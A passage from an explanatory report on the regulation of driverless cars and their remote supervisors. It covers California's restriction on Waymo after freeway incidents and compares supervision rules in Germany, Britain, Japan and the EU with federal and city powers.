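The department used its new power quickly. A day after the incident on Interstate 280, it barred the company from the roads where a mistake could do the most damage, without cutting off everyone who relied on the service. It was slower to tell the public, which learned of the restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect. The measures that followed the May incidents had also failed to prevent the November ones. A regulator that escalates in small steps gives a company a chance to fix a problem, but it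 may leave road workers at risk while it finds out that a step was too small.

Another weakness of the narrow scope is that city streets also have construction zones and police officers, and a car that misreads a closure on a freeway may misread one in town. Lower speeds make the mistake less dangerous in town, which is a fair reason to treat freeways differently, but the restriction doesn't fix the software.

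To return, Waymo must satisfy the department that it has corrected the problem. Paoletto reports that the company will have to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The rules don't set a pass mark. Within five days of receiving the order, Waymo could request a hearing, which the department would have to hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction would stay in force in the meantime.

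The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the mistake is. If a car wrongly enters one closure in every 1,000 it meets, it still has about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of handling 1,000 closures without a mistake. After about 3,000 closures, that chance falls to 5 percent. Waymo could gather those encounters with a specialist on board and should count every time the specialist had to take over as a failure.

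The department's reasons concern the cars, not the remote staff. Better training or faster phone lines would probably not have stopped a car that did not detect a need for help, but requiring cars to contact an agent before entering any road with cones across it might have.

### Germany, Britain, Japan and the European Union

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres remotely. When the vehicle can't continue, it must propose a manoeuvre and give the supervisor enough information to judge it. If the supervisor orders something that would endanger people, the vehicle must not comply and must put itself in a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree.

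German law requires cars to reject dangerous advice, while American companies promise that theirs will. But a legal duty doesn't give the software better information, so a car subject to German law might also have accepted the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. An engineering degree would help a supervisor diagnose a fault, but it wouldn't obviously help them answer that kind of question correctly.

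When nobody in a vehicle is responsible for driving, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed company, the operator, to detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The Act leaves most of the details to later regulations, including what staff the operator needs. A company that gives the regulator false safety information, or withholds safety information, may be committing a crime, and so may senior managers who were involved.

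Since April 2023, Japan has allowed driverless services with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. The company must appoint a supervisor, who sits in the vehicle or watches from a monitoring site. After a crash, the supervisor must contact the emergency services and send someone to the scene. Supervisors don't need a driving licence, because the law doesn't treat them as drivers. Japan's approach fits the job Waymo and Motional describe better than California's licence rule does.

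Japan also has national rules for delivery robots. A remotely operated robot may use the sidewalk at up to 6 km/h if its operator has notified the commission. It must give way to pedestrians and carry an emergency stop button. A bystander can press the button to stop a robot that is about to hit someone, but it would not have helped Ackerman, because the robot in her way had already stopped and she needed it to move.

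Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A two-person check like the one in Foodstuffs' trial achieves little if the second person simply trusts the first.

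Article 14 covers fewer of the machines in this field than its wording suggests. It doesn't apply directly to robotaxis, because vehicle approval law deals with cars, and an ordinary customer-service chatbot isn't normally high-risk. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties, so even on that timetable the Article 14 duty would be only four months old. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

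| Law | Who must be available | How fast | Powers over the machine | Who faces the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Remote staff who know the car's situation | 30 seconds to answer officials, 2 minutes to send a geofencing order | Immobilise it, let an official move it, or move it as directed | The company, through its permit |
| Germany | A technical supervisor | Without delay, with no set number of seconds | Switch it off, approve a manoeuvre | The vehicle's keeper, who is liable for harm |
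| Britain | A licensed operator | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | The operator, through fines or its licence |
| Japan, driverless vehicles | A supervisor on board or at a monitoring site | Immediately after a crash | Monitor it, respond to a crash or police order | The company, through its permit |
| EU, Article 14 | People with the necessary training and authority | No set time | Override it or stop it | The provider or user of the system, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |

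California is the only one of the five to set a time limit in seconds. This makes it possible to prove that a company was too slow, while "without delay" is open to argument. But a company may staff its team to meet the limit and neglect what the limit doesn't cover, such as how long the car blocks the road.

### Rules in use and rules on paper

Withdrawing a company's permit has the best record of any sanction. Cruise's driverless service in California ended when it lost its permit, and the threat to Waymo's freeway trips led the company to act beyond California. In both cases, a regulator could within a day stop the company from earning money.

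California's 30-second limit and its notices have been in force since July 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether these rules have changed anything without published call times or a count of notices. The storm of 18 November would have been a good occasion to check, because if San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo that day, the city should have a record of how long they waited.

Japan's supervisor rule has been tested on a small scale in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, where one remote supervisor can oversee three carts on a former railway line. One of the carts hit a parked bicycle in October 2023. Nobody was hurt, and the service stayed closed for several months while the operator dealt with the cause. This is encouraging, but carts that travel at 12 km/h on a reserved path are fairly easy to run and supervise.

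Germany's law has been in force much longer, though no operator there has supervised a fleet the size of Waymo's through a blackout. Most of Britain's system is not yet in force. The government has planned to bring in the full Act in the second half of 2027, so the regulations on operators' staff can still take account of what happened in San Francisco. They could, for example, set time limits both for answering the phone and for moving a car that blocks an emergency vehicle.

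### Washington's part

The United States has no federal equivalent of California's rules for remote assistants. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked the federal regulator, NHTSA, to investigate how companies use them. He accepts that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may make the cars safer, but argues that nobody is checking. NHTSA doesn't have to act on his request.

Federal law could also weaken California's rules. NHTSA regulates how vehicles are built, and the law firm Covington thinks federal law may override the state's requirements for a voice link and an indicator light because they concern the car's design. A rule about who answers a telephone is harder to describe as vehicle design, so the 30-second phone line requirement seems less likely to be overridden than the voice link. Covington adds that state and federal politicians have promised to undo the rules, and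 that the Teamsters, a union whose members include truck drivers, have vowed to take legal action.

### What cities want

In September 2026, San Diego's city council called for more safeguards around robotaxis. Trevellyan (2026) notes in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* that driverless taxis had been in the news for obstructing first responders. California cities can't impose many safeguards themselves, because the state's motor vehicle department issues the permits and its utilities commission separately regulates the passenger service. City police can write notices, parking officers can write tickets, and emergency officials can order cars out of an area while an emergency lasts.

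Cities have a good case for more power over driverless cars, because their crews push the stalled ones and their dispatchers know which streets a fire engine needs. The companies can reasonably answer that a trip across Los Angeles County passes through many cities, and a car can't follow different driving rules in each one. A council might also use its power to protect local taxi firms from competition.

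Britain's law gives local authorities more power than California's does, because a company that wants a permit for a taxi-like driverless service in an area needs the consent of the authority that licenses taxis there. California could send its cities the monthly reports on stuck cars, with the locations, and require the department to hold a hearing when a city shows that cars from one fleet keep blocking the same fire station or hospital entrance. Cities would not have a veto, and the driving rules would stay the same across the state.
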